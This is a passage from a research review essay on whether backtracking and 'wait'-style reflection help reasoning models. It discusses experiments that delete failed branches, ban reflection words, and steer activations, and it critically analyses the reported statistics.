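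Their comparison of short and long traces controls better for difficulty, because they took the shortest and longest of a model's completed traces for each question. Across three mathematics competitions, Llama-Nemotron-Super-49B was right in 63.4% of its shortest traces, 28.9% of its longest and 47.7% of traces picked at random. Harder problems may still need longer traces. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B used an average of 5,300 tokens on the third of the problems that it found easiest and 15,700 on the hardest third.

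The researchers also trained Qwen-2.5-32B on 1,000 questions, using the shortest of ten traces for each. It averaged 57.9% on the mathematics problems, compared with 56.3% when trained on randomly chosen traces and 56.0% when trained on the longest. These short traces were real searches that kept their backtracking, unlike linear rewrites.

### Selecting traces with few failed steps

Feng and colleagues tested in two ways whether the correlation was causal. In the first test, a model wrote 64 traces for each problem in AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond, and the researchers submitted only the answer from the trace with the lowest FSF. On AIME 2025, this raised accuracy by roughly 5 to 13 points over picking a trace at random. Choosing by length or by share of review usually helped too, but less.

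The gains don't appear to come from a strong judge that already had the answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet drew all the graphs without access to the correct answers, and it was the weakest of the tested models on these problems. Its math accuracy rose by up to 12 points when it chose among its own traces.

The researchers call this causal evidence, but the test only changes which finished trace they submit. Choosing traces with few failed steps would raise accuracy even if failed steps were only a symptom of trouble, just as choosing people without a fever would produce a healthier group even if fever did no harm. The test does show that the FSF is a useful predictor on new problems and a better one than length.

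When the researchers repeated the test on 180 of the harder HARP problems, selecting by FSF again helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok 3 mini and R1, but Qwen's accuracy fell to zero when they chose its shortest traces or those with the least review. They suspect that these problems were in Qwen's training data. That may be so, though memorised answers would presumably be right in short traces as well.

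### The editing experiment

The second test changed the traces themselves. Feng and colleagues took 80 HARP traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 160 from GPT-OSS-120B, all of which had ended in wrong answers. Claude marked where each failed branch began and quoted the first 20 words of every step, so that a program could find the passage in the text. For the first and the last failed branch in each trace, the researchers then prepared three prefixes:

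- Branch kept: the trace up to the end of the failed branch, with everything after it removed.
- Branch deleted: the trace up to the start of the failed branch.
- Branch summarised: the trace up to the start of the failed branch, followed by a short summary of that branch.

In the rectangle trace, the first prefix would run up to the discovery that the right angle is not at 5+10i. The second would contain little more than the problem. The third might add a note that 5+10i doesn't work.

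The original model wrote eight continuations from each prefix, with no limit on length. Two branches, three versions and eight continuations for each of 240 traces make 11,520 continuations in all. These are the percentages that reached the right answer:

| Model | Failed branch | Kept | Deleted | Summarised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | First | 20.89 | 29.42 | 28.14 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Last | 9.72 | 23.75 | 22.57 |
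| GPT-OSS-120B | First | 28.05 | 36.41 | 29.51 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Last | 16.50 | 27.33 | 25.22 |

Deleting the failed branch raised accuracy by 8.5 and 14.0 points for R1, and by 8.4 and 10.8 points for GPT-OSS-120B. The reported margins of error, between 0.7 and 1.7 points, are about what the randomness of the continuations alone would produce, so they probably leave out the uncertainty from using only 80 or 160 traces. Even so, all four gains are large.

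All of these traces had originally failed, but the "kept" column shows that R1 found the right answer in about a fifth of its new attempts when it continued after the first failed branch with that branch still in its context. Many of the original failures were therefore partly due to chance. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports the same in a different set-up, where models restarted from the last valid step before an error. Some failures persisted in every new continuation, while in others at least one continuation reached the right answer.

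Feng and colleagues conclude that failed branches "bias subsequent exploration" even after the model has backtracked, and that current models do not fully "unsee" their mistakes. The table shows that, on these traces, the models did worse with the failed branch left in than with it deleted. It is much less clear whether this holds for failed branches in general, because of how the researchers chose the traces.

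### Why it matters that every trace had failed

Some failed branches help a model, for example by ruling out a case, and others mislead it. Misleading branches are more common in traces that end in wrong answers, because they make wrong answers more likely. If researchers delete branches only from those traces, they will overestimate how much deletion helps.

An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that a model has reached a certain point in a problem, and that from there it always writes one of two failed branches, each half of the time. After the helpful branch it solves the problem in 60% of cases, and after the misleading one in 20%. The success rate from a prefix is the average over everything that the model might write next:

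*V*(prefix) = Σ *P*(branch | prefix) × *V*(prefix + branch) = 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40%

On average, then, failed branches make no difference here. Now let the model write 100 traces and sort them by outcome:

| Traces | After the helpful branch | After the misleading branch | Success rate with branch kept | Success rate with branch deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 that ended wrong | 20 | 40 | 33.3% | 40% |
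| 40 that ended right | 30 | 10 | 50% | 40% |

Deleting failed branches from only the 60 wrong traces would raise accuracy on those traces by 6.7 points, while deleting them from only the 40 right ones would lower it by 10 points. The average effect across all 100 traces is zero. If the two branches had differed more, with success rates of 80% and 0%, the gain in the wrong traces would have been 26.7 points, and the average effect would still have been zero.

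Selection alone could therefore produce gains as large as those that Feng and colleagues measured. Whether it did depends on how much failed branches differ from one another, which can't be determined from the averages. The formula is also exact only if researchers choose the cutting point before seeing the rest of the trace, whereas Claude located the branches in finished traces. Even so, selection clearly distorts the results in favour of deletion.

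Feng and colleagues did not edit any correct traces. A study could fix this by sampling traces regardless of their answers, deleting failed branches from all of them, and reporting the results for right and wrong traces together. Yuan and colleagues came closest to this test when they pruned traces that nearly always led to right answers. The pruning lowered accuracy, but it mostly removed checks rather than failed attempts.

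### Deleting a branch or restarting earlier

The "deleted" prefix is the same trace as the "kept" prefix, cut at an earlier point. The two versions therefore differ in how far the model has followed its original approach, as well as in whether they include the failed branch. Restarting earlier may help for reasons unrelated to the failed branch, since the model might have misread the problem or chosen a poor method and would have a better chance of choosing differently.

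In *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026) cut failed Qwen3-4B traces from AIME 2026 at ten evenly spaced points, without looking for failed branches, and sampled 16 continuations from each point. In the traces they display, the success rate is high after early cuts, then drops sharply and stays low. Part of the fall may be because later cuts left fewer tokens for the continuation, which had to fit within the original response's token limit. The sharp drops could also mark where a failed branch began, in which case both factors may contribute.

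The figures from Feng and colleagues give some indication that the failed branches themselves affect success. R1's success rate is 29.4% when the trace is cut before the first failed branch, 20.9% after it, 23.8% before the last failed branch and 9.7% after that. For GPT-OSS-120B, the rates are 36.4%, 28.1%, 27.3% and 16.5%. Nearly all of the decline therefore occurs within the failed branches rather than between them. If only distance along the trace mattered, success should also have fallen between them.

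This pattern is suggestive, but traces with a single failed branch make it harder to interpret. In these traces, the first failed branch is also the last, so "before the last branch" is an earlier point than "after the first". These traces raise the third figure, and Feng and colleagues do not report separate results for traces with two or more failed branches.

Their experiment also lacks a fresh start, in which the model attempts the same problem with no prefix. If R1 solved these problems 35% of the time from scratch, even the text before the first failed branch was harmful and it would be best to discard the whole trace, whereas a 20% success rate would mean that text was worth keeping. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) used this kind of control, comparing continuations from a prefix with fresh attempts that had the same total number of tokens. Two popular interpretations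 of reasoning traces, that a breakthrough moment decides the outcome and that the outcome is visible early on, largely failed under these controls.

An even more direct test would have the model continue from the same point and change only the text in its context. For example, researchers could replace the failed branch with an equally long passage of correct but unhelpful work. The summary condition comes closest to this, because the "summarised" and "deleted" prefixes return the model to the same point and differ only in the summary.

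### What the summaries add

For R1, replacing a failed branch with a summary kept 85% of the gain from deleting it when the branch was the first to fail and 92% when it was the last. For GPT-OSS-120B, summarizing the last failed branch kept about 80%. In these three cases, telling the model about the failed route did little damage, and most of the gain came from removing the full text of the attempt and returning to the earlier point.

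In the remaining case, replacing GPT-OSS-120B's first failed branch with a summary gave accuracy only 1.5 points higher than keeping the full branch and 6.9 points lower than deleting it. Even a brief mention of the failed branch seems to have hurt accuracy here, and the reason is unclear. A difference in restart points can't explain this comparison, unlike the others in Feng and colleagues' experiment, so it provides some of their better evidence for bias.

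Summarizing the failed branches did no better than deleting them in any of the four rows. If the branches had contained useful information, such as which routes to avoid, a good summary would be expected to preserve it and help the model. Perhaps the summaries left out whatever was useful. The choice of traces also matters, because useful failed branches would more often have led to right answers, and the experiment did not include traces with right answers.

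A separate study with a fresh-start baseline gives better support for the idea of bias. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models problems either alone or with one or two wrong solutions in the prompt, and told the models to check these solutions before writing their own. They used only questions on which the strongest open models had given both right and wrong answers. On 132 questions from GPQA-Diamond, GPT-OSS-120B scored 58.2% with no solution in the prompt and 35.7% with one wrong solution. Most of the open models lost 10 to 20 points on competition mathematics. Stronger models lost less. GPT-5 fell from 87.5% to 81.7% on 13 problems from AIME 2025 and barely changed on 10 from AIME 2024.

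Cheng and colleagues also examined how the drafts influenced the new solutions. They used the Game of 24, a version of Countdown with four numbers and a fixed target of 24. They represented each solution as a tree of operations and counted the changes needed to turn one tree into another. Solutions that models wrote after seeing a wrong draft were closer to that draft than solutions they wrote from scratch. Telling the models in the prompt that the draft was wrong didn't remove the effect. This is relevant to backtracking because a model that writes "this doesn't work" also has a statement in its context that the attempt was wrong.

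These drafts were complete solutions with wrong answers, and many came from other models. A failed branch is usually shorter, and the model that wrote it has already abandoned it. Cheng and colleagues suggest that failed branches may have the same effect, but leave the question to future research. Their study does show that wrong reasoning in a model's context can lower its accuracy on problems that were not selected for the model having just failed them.

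It also shows that keeping parts of a failed draft can work better than discarding all of it. In one variant, the model first wrote a general strategy, then used it to filter the incorrect draft, keeping only steps that seemed correct and useful. On 21 problems from HMMT 2025, another mathematics competition, Nemotron-32B scored 80.4% with no draft, 65.5% with the raw draft and 92.0% with the filtered one. Other models gained less or nothing from filtering, and the extra passes required more computation.

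### Exploring without keeping the failures in view

The editing experiment removed one failed branch but didn't limit how the models explored afterwards. R1 could still try routes, double back and check its work at any length, and Feng and colleagues counted a continuation as right regardless of how many detours it contained. The gains therefore aren't evidence that models would do better if they explored less. They suggest that a model may benefit from trying a route and then no longer having the failed attempt in its context.

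In *Free()*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a system that works this way on every problem, including those the model would have solved anyway. The model reasons normally for 5,000 tokens. A small trained add-on then selects passages of the trace to delete, a program removes them, and the model continues. The researchers trained the add-on only on deletions after which eight continuations were at least as accurate as before.

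Deleting failed branches raised Qwen3-8B's average on six difficult benchmarks from 44.2% to 48.1%, and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's from 57.5% to 62.3%. The largest model tested in full, with 235 billion parameters, gained only 1.3 points. Accuracy depends heavily on what the system deletes. Two cruder methods, which discard tokens that have received little attention from the model, lowered Qwen3-8B's average to 42.1% and 37.7%.

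Because this system runs on all problems, its results aren't biased by selecting only failed traces. But it deletes any passage it classifies as redundant, not just failed branches. Some of the improvement also comes from preventing repetitive loops, which occurred in 26 of the 31 Qwen3-8B traces that reached the length limit on AIME problems. A shorter trace may prevent these loops whether or not the deleted passages would have misled the model.

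A model that can no longer see a failed branch may make the same mistake again. Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Search, Fail, Recover*, where they trained small models to backtrack on puzzles. When a model backtracked, a program removed the failed branch from its view. In a second version, the program replaced the branch with a short note that gave the reason for the failure and summarized the abandoned steps. On four-by-four Sudoku, models with the notes solved notably more puzzles than models without them.

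Summaries did not help R1 in the editing experiment, which seems to conflict with the Sudoku result. The tasks may explain the difference. A small Sudoku grid offers few legal moves at each point, so a model with no record of its last mistake is quite likely to repeat it, while a competition problem offers many more ways to proceed. The Sudoku notes also came from a program that could verify that the branch had broken a rule, whereas a language model's summary of an abandoned mathematical argument may be vague or wrong.

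*Structured Thoughts For Improved Reasoning And Context Pruning* (2026) tested a broader version of this idea, deleting successful attempts as well as failed ones. Llama-Nemotron-8B wrote each step as an attempt followed by its outcome, and the system deleted the attempt as soon as the outcome appeared. Scores on mathematics benchmarks fell by an average of 8.76% relative to keeping the attempts. One likely cause, according to the paper, is that misplaced boundaries between steps left the model with an incomplete outcome and no working from which to recover the rest.

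## Suppressing "wait" and backtracking while the model writes

In Feng and colleagues' editing experiment, the models could backtrack freely once they had started again. Suppression limits backtracking while the model writes. The model starts from the problem alone, and a program either blocks certain words or shifts the model's internal activity so that it backtracks less. Nobody who knows the answer supplies any of the reasoning, so the hindsight problem doesn't arise. Suppression is therefore a more direct test of whether a model needs non-linear steps to find an answer, provided that it stops the steps themselves as well as the words that mark them.

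### How to ban a word

A language model writes one token at a time, in a loop:

1. The model gives every token *i* in its vocabulary a score *z*ᵢ, known as a logit.
2. A formula turns the scores into probabilities: *p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ).
3. A program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and goes back to the first step.

To ban a word, researchers replace its score with a large negative number after the model scores the possible next tokens. The word's probability drops to practically zero, and the other tokens' probabilities rise in proportion to their original values.

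Suppose a model working on the rectangle problem has just written the wrong vertex, 13−5i, and only three tokens have a real chance of coming next: "Wait" with a score of 5, "So" with 4 and "Let" with 3. Their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. Banning "Wait" raises "So" to 73% and "Let" to 27%. "So" probably leads straight to the wrong final answer. "Let" may lead to "Let me compute the dot product", in which case the model finds its mistake anyway. How much the ban reduces accuracy therefore depends on how many other ways the model can start a check.

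Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) applied such a ban to a range of reasoning models in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, and named the method NoWait. To build the list of banned words, they made 32 runs of QwQ-32B on AIME 2025, split the traces at blank lines and picked out frequent words. They describe the list as having 15 words, but the printed list has 17. It includes interjections ("ah", "hmm", "oh" and "wait"), words for checking ("verify", "check", "double-check" and "again") and words for considering other options ("maybe", "other", "another", "alternative" and "alternatively"). The other four are the everyday words "any", "but", "however" and "now".

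They then searched each model's vocabulary for every token that contains one of these words, which catches variants such as "WAIT". The search also matches unrelated words, since "know" contains "now" and "many" contains "any", so they removed unreasonable matches by hand, giving the example of "Ohio", which contains "oh". Even then, the list covers much more than backtracking, because a proof with no backtracking may still say "now substitute" or "for any *x*".

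### Results on mathematics

These results are for the three text models that Wang and colleagues classify as trained by reinforcement learning. AMC 2023 is a set of 40 competition problems that are easier than AIME problems.

| Model | Benchmark | Normal accuracy (%) | Accuracy with ban (%) | Normal tokens | Tokens with ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | AMC 2023 | 91.25 | 95.50 | 7,542 | 5,267 |
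| QwQ-32B | AIME 2024 | 73.33 | 71.33 | 14,142 | 11,907 |
| QwQ-32B | AIME 2025 | 66.67 | 68.00 | 15,240 | 10,548 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | AMC 2023 | 90.00 | 96.00 | 6,366 | 4,524 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | AIME 2024 | 70.00 | 69.33 | 15,161 | 11,185 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | AIME 2025 | 59.33 | 62.67 | 16,257 | 12,490 |
| Qwen3-32B | AMC 2023 | 97.50 | 96.67 | 6,424 | 5,560 |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2024 | 81.33 | 83.33 | 12,720 | 10,732 |
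| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2025 | 66.67 | 64.44 | 14,987 | 12,930 |

Suppressing the 17 words made traces 13% to 31% shorter, and accuracy rose about as often as it fell. Cruder shortening did far more damage. When the researchers inserted a sentence saying that the model had finished thinking, and capped the response at 10,000 tokens, QwQ-32B's accuracy fell to 46.67% on AIME 2024 and 40.00% on AIME 2025. So these models need to reason at length on such problems, but they can apparently do so without the suppressed words.

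The figures come from the preprint, and the last row is inconsistent. The preprint gives the change as −2.67 points, but 66.67 minus 64.44 is 2.23. Each AIME has 30 problems, so the stated five runs would give 150 answers, and no whole number of right answers out of 150 gives 64.44%. The figure may come from three runs, since 58 out of 90 is 64.44%, or it may be a misprint for 64.00%, which is 96 out of 150 and matches the stated change. The 91.25% for QwQ-32B on AMC 2023 has a similar problem, since it would be 182.5 right answers out of 200. Wang and colleagues later published the work at EMNLP, a language processing conference, with the same headline claim that the ban shortens traces "without compromising model utility".

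### What a two-point change is worth

With 150 answers, each one counts for two-thirds of a percentage point. QwQ-32B's loss of 2 points on AIME 2024 is therefore three fewer correct answers, and Phi-4-reasoning-plus's gain of 3.3 points on AIME 2025 is five more.

Differences of this size arise easily by chance. A model that always solves 16 of the 30 problems, never solves 4, and solves each of the other 10 half of the time has an expected score of 70%. Over five runs, those 10 problems amount to 50 coin tosses, so the number of correct answers has a standard deviation of √(50 × 0.25), or about 3.5. The difference between two such sets of five runs has a standard deviation of 5 answers, or 3.3 points. Even if the ban had no effect, a gap of more than 3.3 points would appear in about one comparison out of three.

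If we read the doubtful figure as 64.00%, the six AIME comparisons pooled together show a net gain of two correct answers out of 900. On the same assumptions, chance would typically move that total by about 12 answers. The data are therefore consistent with no effect, but also with a real loss of about two percentage points. A large loss on these problems is unlikely for the three models taken together.

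The scoring rules may also have favoured the ban. A trace that reached 32,768 tokens before the model had finished reasoning counted as wrong, so shortening traces can raise accuracy by letting the model finish within the limit. On the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 69.19% to 63.13% with the ban, equivalent to 12 of the 198 questions. Wang and colleagues describe the decreases on this benchmark as slight.

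### Models trained by distillation lose more

The same ban did clear harm to smaller models that had learned to reason by distillation:

| Model | Training | AIME 2024, normal | AIME 2024, ban | AIME 2025, normal | AIME 2025, ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Reinforcement learning | 81.33 | 83.33 | 66.67 | 64.44 |
| Qwen3-14B | Distillation | 78.67 | 73.33 | 78.00 | 61.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | Distillation | 77.33 | 72.67 | 74.61 | 60.00 |
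| Qwen3-4B | Distillation | 70.00 | 65.33 | 70.00 | 56.67 |
| Llama-Nemotron-Nano-8B | Distillation | 39.33 | 30.67 | 44.67 | 33.33 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Distillation | 34.67 | 26.67 | 40.00 | 31.33 |

The three distilled Qwen3 models lost 13 to 17 points on AIME 2025, or 20 to 25 correct answers each, far more than chance would explain. On the easier AMC problems, the five distilled models changed by at most 3 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that distilled models depend on the reflection words because they copied the whole structure of another model's traces. This agrees with Kou and colleagues' finding that models pick up "wait" mainly by imitation. A model trained only on checks that begin with "Wait" may have no other way to begin one, whereas reinforcement learning rewards a right answer however the model words its checks.

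The contrast on AIME 2025 is less clear than it looks because, without the ban, Qwen3-32B scored unexpectedly lower than all three of its smaller relatives. With the ban, the four models rank by size, as expected, at 64.44%, 61.33%, 60.00% and 56.67%. Qwen3-32B's small loss may therefore be partly due to an unusually low normal score, and the smaller models' large losses partly due to unusually high ones. On AIME 2024, where the normal scores also rank by size, the distilled Qwen3 models lost about 5 points each while Qwen3-32B gained 2. That is probably a safer estimate of the difference within this family. Qwen3-4B's reported rise from 53.54% to 76.26% on GPQA-Diamond under the ban looks wrong, since it would put the model well ahead of Qwen3-32B.

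Size could also explain the difference, since the distilled models are all smaller than Qwen3-32B. But Phi-4-reasoning-plus has only 14 billion parameters and lost no accuracy on average, which counts against this explanation.

### Losses on images

On problems with pictures, even models trained by reinforcement learning did worse. Wang and colleagues tested Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking and QvQ-72B-Preview on four benchmarks (accuracy in per cent):

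| Benchmark | Kimi-VL, normal | Kimi-VL, ban | QvQ, normal | QvQ, ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 57.00 | 55.20 | 66.85 | 66.74 |
| MMMU-Pro | 61.27 | 58.73 | 65.77 | 63.79 |
| MathVista | 71.50 | 69.40 | 73.54 | 70.92 |
| EMMA-mini | 34.75 | 27.50 | 32.00 | 28.00 |

Accuracy fell in all eight comparisons, mostly by small amounts. If the ban had no effect, all eight would fall about once in 256 times (somewhat more often in practice, since MMMU-Pro builds on MMMU). The largest drop, 7.25 points, was on EMMA-mini, whose problems require reasoning about an image and text together. Kimi-VL lost about a fifth of its correct answers there, while its traces shrank from 5,734 to 2,269 tokens.

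One of the paper's examples suggests that the ban may remove useful reasoning along with the hesitation. QvQ was given a video of a pendulum and asked how its energy changes when the experimenter adds an object, ignoring friction. In the normal trace of 2,119 tokens, it goes back and forth between the options and settles on "keep same" because energy is conserved. In the 445-token trace written under the ban, it describes the video from beginning to end and then gives the same answer without any reason. Wang and colleagues present the short trace as more straightforward. It is, but it also leaves out the physics, which could easily lead the model to a wrong answer on a harder question.

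### A small model with little room to write

Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, banned a shorter list of words in R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's output: "wait", "hmm", "hold on", "alternatively", "maybe", "however", "but" and "okay". Accuracy fell from 79.2% to 77.7% on MATH-500 and from 20.4% to 18.8% on AIME 2025. The average MATH-500 response shrank from 3,760 tokens to 2,547. The paper reports that average accuracy over six benchmarks rose slightly, from 43.9% to 44.0%, but the six published scores average 41.5% without the ban and 40.9% with it.

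Wang and colleagues' results suggest that a small distilled model like this one would lose more accuracy than it did. The limit on response length probably explains why it didn't. Ding and colleagues allowed 8,192 tokens, a quarter of Wang and colleagues' limit, and the model's normal AIME responses averaged more than 7,200. Many must have been cut off before the answer, and a ban that saves 2,000 tokens would let some of them finish.

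An error analysis in the paper supports this explanation. Failures from excessive reflection or from running out of room fell from 86% to 37% under the ban. If these are shares of the wrong answers on MATH-500, they dropped from about 18 problems in 100 to about 8. Yet overall accuracy didn't improve, so other kinds of failure must have risen from about 3 in 100 to about 14. On that reading, the ban caused many more reasoning errors, which happened to cancel out the benefit of shorter output. Ding and colleagues conclude that the banned words are unnecessary for effective reasoning, but their result supports this only for a model that has to work within a tight length limit.

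### Banning only the hesitant "wait"

A total ban blocks necessary rechecks along with unnecessary ones. In *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to tell the two apart while the model is writing. They targeted reflections that only confirm what came before, like the midpoint check near the end of the rectangle trace.

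The researchers had R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B solve 500 problems and used a larger model to sort the smaller model's reflections into self-affirming ones and others. The larger model's labels were 80.6% accurate on 20 problems the researchers had annotated by hand. The smaller model tended to give lower probability to the first words of self-affirming reflections than to those of other reflections. When the researchers had it continue several times from just before a self-affirming reflection, it sometimes reflected and sometimes carried on with the solution. From just before other reflections, it nearly always reflected.

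This suggests a simple rule: ban "wait" only where its probability is below some threshold. With a threshold of 0.3, the model can still write "wait" wherever it gives the word a probability of at least 30%. With a threshold of 0.9, hardly any "wait" survives. Liu and colleagues tried five thresholds on five models, with up to 32,000 tokens per response. These are some of their results on AIME 2024, with eight responses per problem (accuracy in per cent):

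| Model | No ban | Below 0.3 | Below 0.7 | Below 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 31.7 | 27.5 | 26.7 | 28.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 50.8 | 57.1 | 53.3 | 47.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 70.4 | 72.1 | 70.0 | 66.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 78.3 | 77.5 | 77.1 | 76.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.4 | 82.1 | 81.2 | 78.8 |
| Average | 62.3 | 63.3 | 61.7 | 59.4 |

The individual entries vary widely, as expected with 240 answers each, but the averages are steadier. Removing the hesitant "waits" did not lower the average score on these problems. Removing nearly all "waits" lowered it by 2.9 points, and all five models scored below their normal level. In the coin-toss illustration, chance would typically move an average like this by a little over one point.

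Liu and colleagues report more favourable headline figures, with traces 8.4% to 18.7% shorter and almost no loss of accuracy, averaged over AIME 2024 and three easier benchmarks. But for each model they give results at a threshold that did well on the same test problems, and the average understates the accuracy loss on AIME because it includes the easier benchmarks.

The table also helps separate the effect of distillation from that of size, because three of the models have 32 billion parameters. With nearly every "wait" banned, the distilled model lost 4.1 points on AIME 2024, or ten answers, while the other two lost 1.6 points, or four answers, each. The difference could be due to chance, but it is in the direction Wang and colleagues' account predicts.

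A high probability for "wait" isn't a reliable sign that a check is worth making. Ding and colleagues found that, in the responses with the most "waits", the model gave the word an average probability of 0.88 where it wrote it. They also found that one "wait" makes another much more likely soon afterwards. Liu and colleagues had to leave repetitive loops out of their statistics for a related reason, since a phrase becomes more probable as it recurs. A probability threshold therefore lets through "waits" prompted by earlier ones along with those that come from genuine doubt.

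Both teams also applied a ban while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning. Ding and colleagues had the model write half of its practice attempts under the ban and gave extra credit when those attempts were correct. On the six printed scores, it finished about one point ahead of a model with ordinary training, and its responses were 10% shorter. Liu and colleagues banned hesitant "waits" in different shares of the practice attempts. Average accuracy on three benchmarks was 66.6% with no ban, 65.7% with the ban in a quarter of attempts, 65.2% in half, 64.8% in three-quarters and 62.3% in all of them. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the steady decline suggests that a model learns better when it can use "wait" freely in some of its practice.

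### Banning the word does not ban the act

The main objection to all of these experiments is that a model can check and backtrack without the banned words, as Wang and colleagues' own case study shows. The problem asks for *x* + *y*, where *x* and *y* are positive, *y*³ = *x*² and (*y* − *x*)² = 4*y*². In its normal trace, Qwen3-32B finds that *x* = 27 and *y* = 9, so the answer is 36. It writes "Wait" only after reaching this answer, and then derives the same result five times, by the paper's count.

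Under the ban, the model discards the solution *x* = −*y* because both numbers must be positive, and it also reaches 36. It then writes "Hold on" and substitutes its values into both equations. Next it writes "BUT hold on" (the filter evidently missed the capitalized "BUT") and starts a section headed "ALTERNATIVE APPROACH". There it sets *z* = √*y*, gets *z*² − 2*z* − 3 = 0, rejects the root −1, keeps 3, and arrives at 36 again.

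The trace written under the ban therefore still contains reflection and side exploration, but less of both. Wang and colleagues write that NoWait does not prohibit self-reflection, and suggest that it raises the threshold at which a model reflects. In this example, the ban shortened only the part of the trace that came after the model had found the answer. This fits the view that much reflection is habit, but it doesn't show whether a model can find a hard answer without backtracking.

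Banning words also interferes with ordinary sentences that have nothing to do with reflection. In the pendulum trace, QvQ had to replace "any" and "another" with their Chinese equivalents and "other" with the Spanish "otros". Some of the accuracy losses in distilled and visual models may come from this interference rather than from the loss of reflection.

Accuracy may hold up because the model keeps checking its work in other words, or fall because the ban disrupts its language in general. Researchers could measure the first problem by labelling the non-linear steps that remain in the suppressed traces. For the second, they could ban equally common words unrelated to reflection, such as "so" and "then", and see how much accuracy falls. Wang and colleagues compared NoWait with other ways of shortening traces, which doesn't separate the two problems.

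### Steering the model's internal activity

Another approach tries to reach the act itself. While a model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, the activation *h*. Researchers collect activations from text where the model does something and text where it doesn't, take the average of each set, and subtract one from the other. The result is a direction *v*. They can then alter the activation while the model writes:

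*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

A positive α pushes the model towards the behaviour and a negative α pushes it away. This doesn't ban any words, so the model doesn't need to replace them with synonyms.

Ward, Lin and colleagues found a direction of this kind for backtracking. They computed it from the activations of a base model, meaning one not yet trained in long reasoning. Adding it made the related reasoning model backtrack, but not the base model itself. The base model thus already contained something that reasoning training later connected to backtracking. This fits with the evidence that a model's earlier history shapes how it reflects, but it doesn't show whether backtracking improves answers.

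A second direction in the model's activations suggests what triggers backtracking. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, looked for an internal estimate of how well things are going. They wrote 300 artificial conversations in which a model rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. The direction is Qwen3-8B's average activation after the text satisfies the rule minus its average activation before that point, measured in the first paragraph after the model has worked out the rule.

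Outside the game, on AIME problems, Qwen3-8B's activations moved towards the low end of this direction just before the model backtracked. Fewer traces contained backtracking when Jiang and colleagues pushed the activations towards the high end, and more did when they pushed them towards the low end. They detected backtracking by phrases such as "Wait" and "Actually", so this measurement also depends partly on the model's wording.

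The same push towards the high end also made the model answer "yes" more often when asked whether an unfinished solution would turn out to be correct. The solutions were the same, so the extra confidence had no basis in them. Turning down backtracking in this way may save time when the model is on the right track, but it may also stop the model from catching real mistakes. The main experiments measure backtracking and stated confidence, not accuracy, so they don't show how often each of these happens.

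The internal estimate can also respond to things irrelevant to the task. Jiang and colleagues trained models to prefer an arbitrary word, such as "grapefruit". When these models had to name the parts of a program with their preferred word, they wrote fewer comments and less code, just as they did when pushed towards the high end. If the same signal governs backtracking, a model may sometimes stop checking its work for no good reason.

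### Can steering make the answers better?

In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) tested accuracy directly, using a task where they could mark every backtrack exactly. The task, ChainSearch, is a version of Countdown with six numbers and a target between 100 and 999. They trained a model with only 3 million parameters on search traces. When a trace abandons a branch, it contains the special token BACK and returns to the earlier set of numbers. In one example, the numbers are 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75, and the target is 425. The trace tries 6 × 75 = 450, goes BACK, and then finds 10 × 50 − 75 = 425.

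At each step, the researchers asked whether the target was still reachable without backtracking. They describe 450 as a dead end in this example, although 450 − (3 × 10 − 50 ÷ 10) also gives the target, 425. The mistake may affect only the illustration, but the example still shows a search abandoning a branch that would have worked.

By the end of a trace, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations could rank a right trace above a wrong one about 94% of the time. But pushing the activations towards "correct" did not reliably produce more right answers. In tests on 256 problems with different sets of the model's internal components, the best settings fixed five wrong answers and spoiled three or four right ones. One of the worse settings fixed three and spoiled seven. The intervention also changed how often the model wrote BACK and how long its traces were, but with no consistent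 benefit.

This result may not extend to large reasoning models, because the model is tiny and was trained on only one game. Nwadike and colleagues also targeted correctness in general rather than a particular amount of backtracking. Still, their result shows that it is much easier to change how much a model backtracks than to make it backtrack at the right moments.

Nwadike and colleagues cite two earlier studies with more positive results, SEAL (2025) and a 2026 paper by Zhuang and colleagues on choosing where in a trace to measure the direction. Both reportedly improved accuracy by reducing excessive reflection and switching between approaches. If so, this is better evidence than a word ban that some non-linear steps do harm, because the intervention acts on the behaviour rather than on particular words. It also fits with Liu and colleagues' finding that, at low thresholds, models could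 lose their more hesitant reflections without losing accuracy. Neither result implies that the remaining non-linear steps are unnecessary.

### Changing an answer without words

A model might still backtrack internally even if an intervention removed all backtracking from its written reasoning. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* shows this in Huginn-0125, a model that writes no reasoning. Huginn-0125 has 3.5 billion parameters and passes its internal state through the same four layers repeatedly before it answers. Its developers trained it with varying numbers of passes, so researchers can stop it after any pass and read the answer it would give then.

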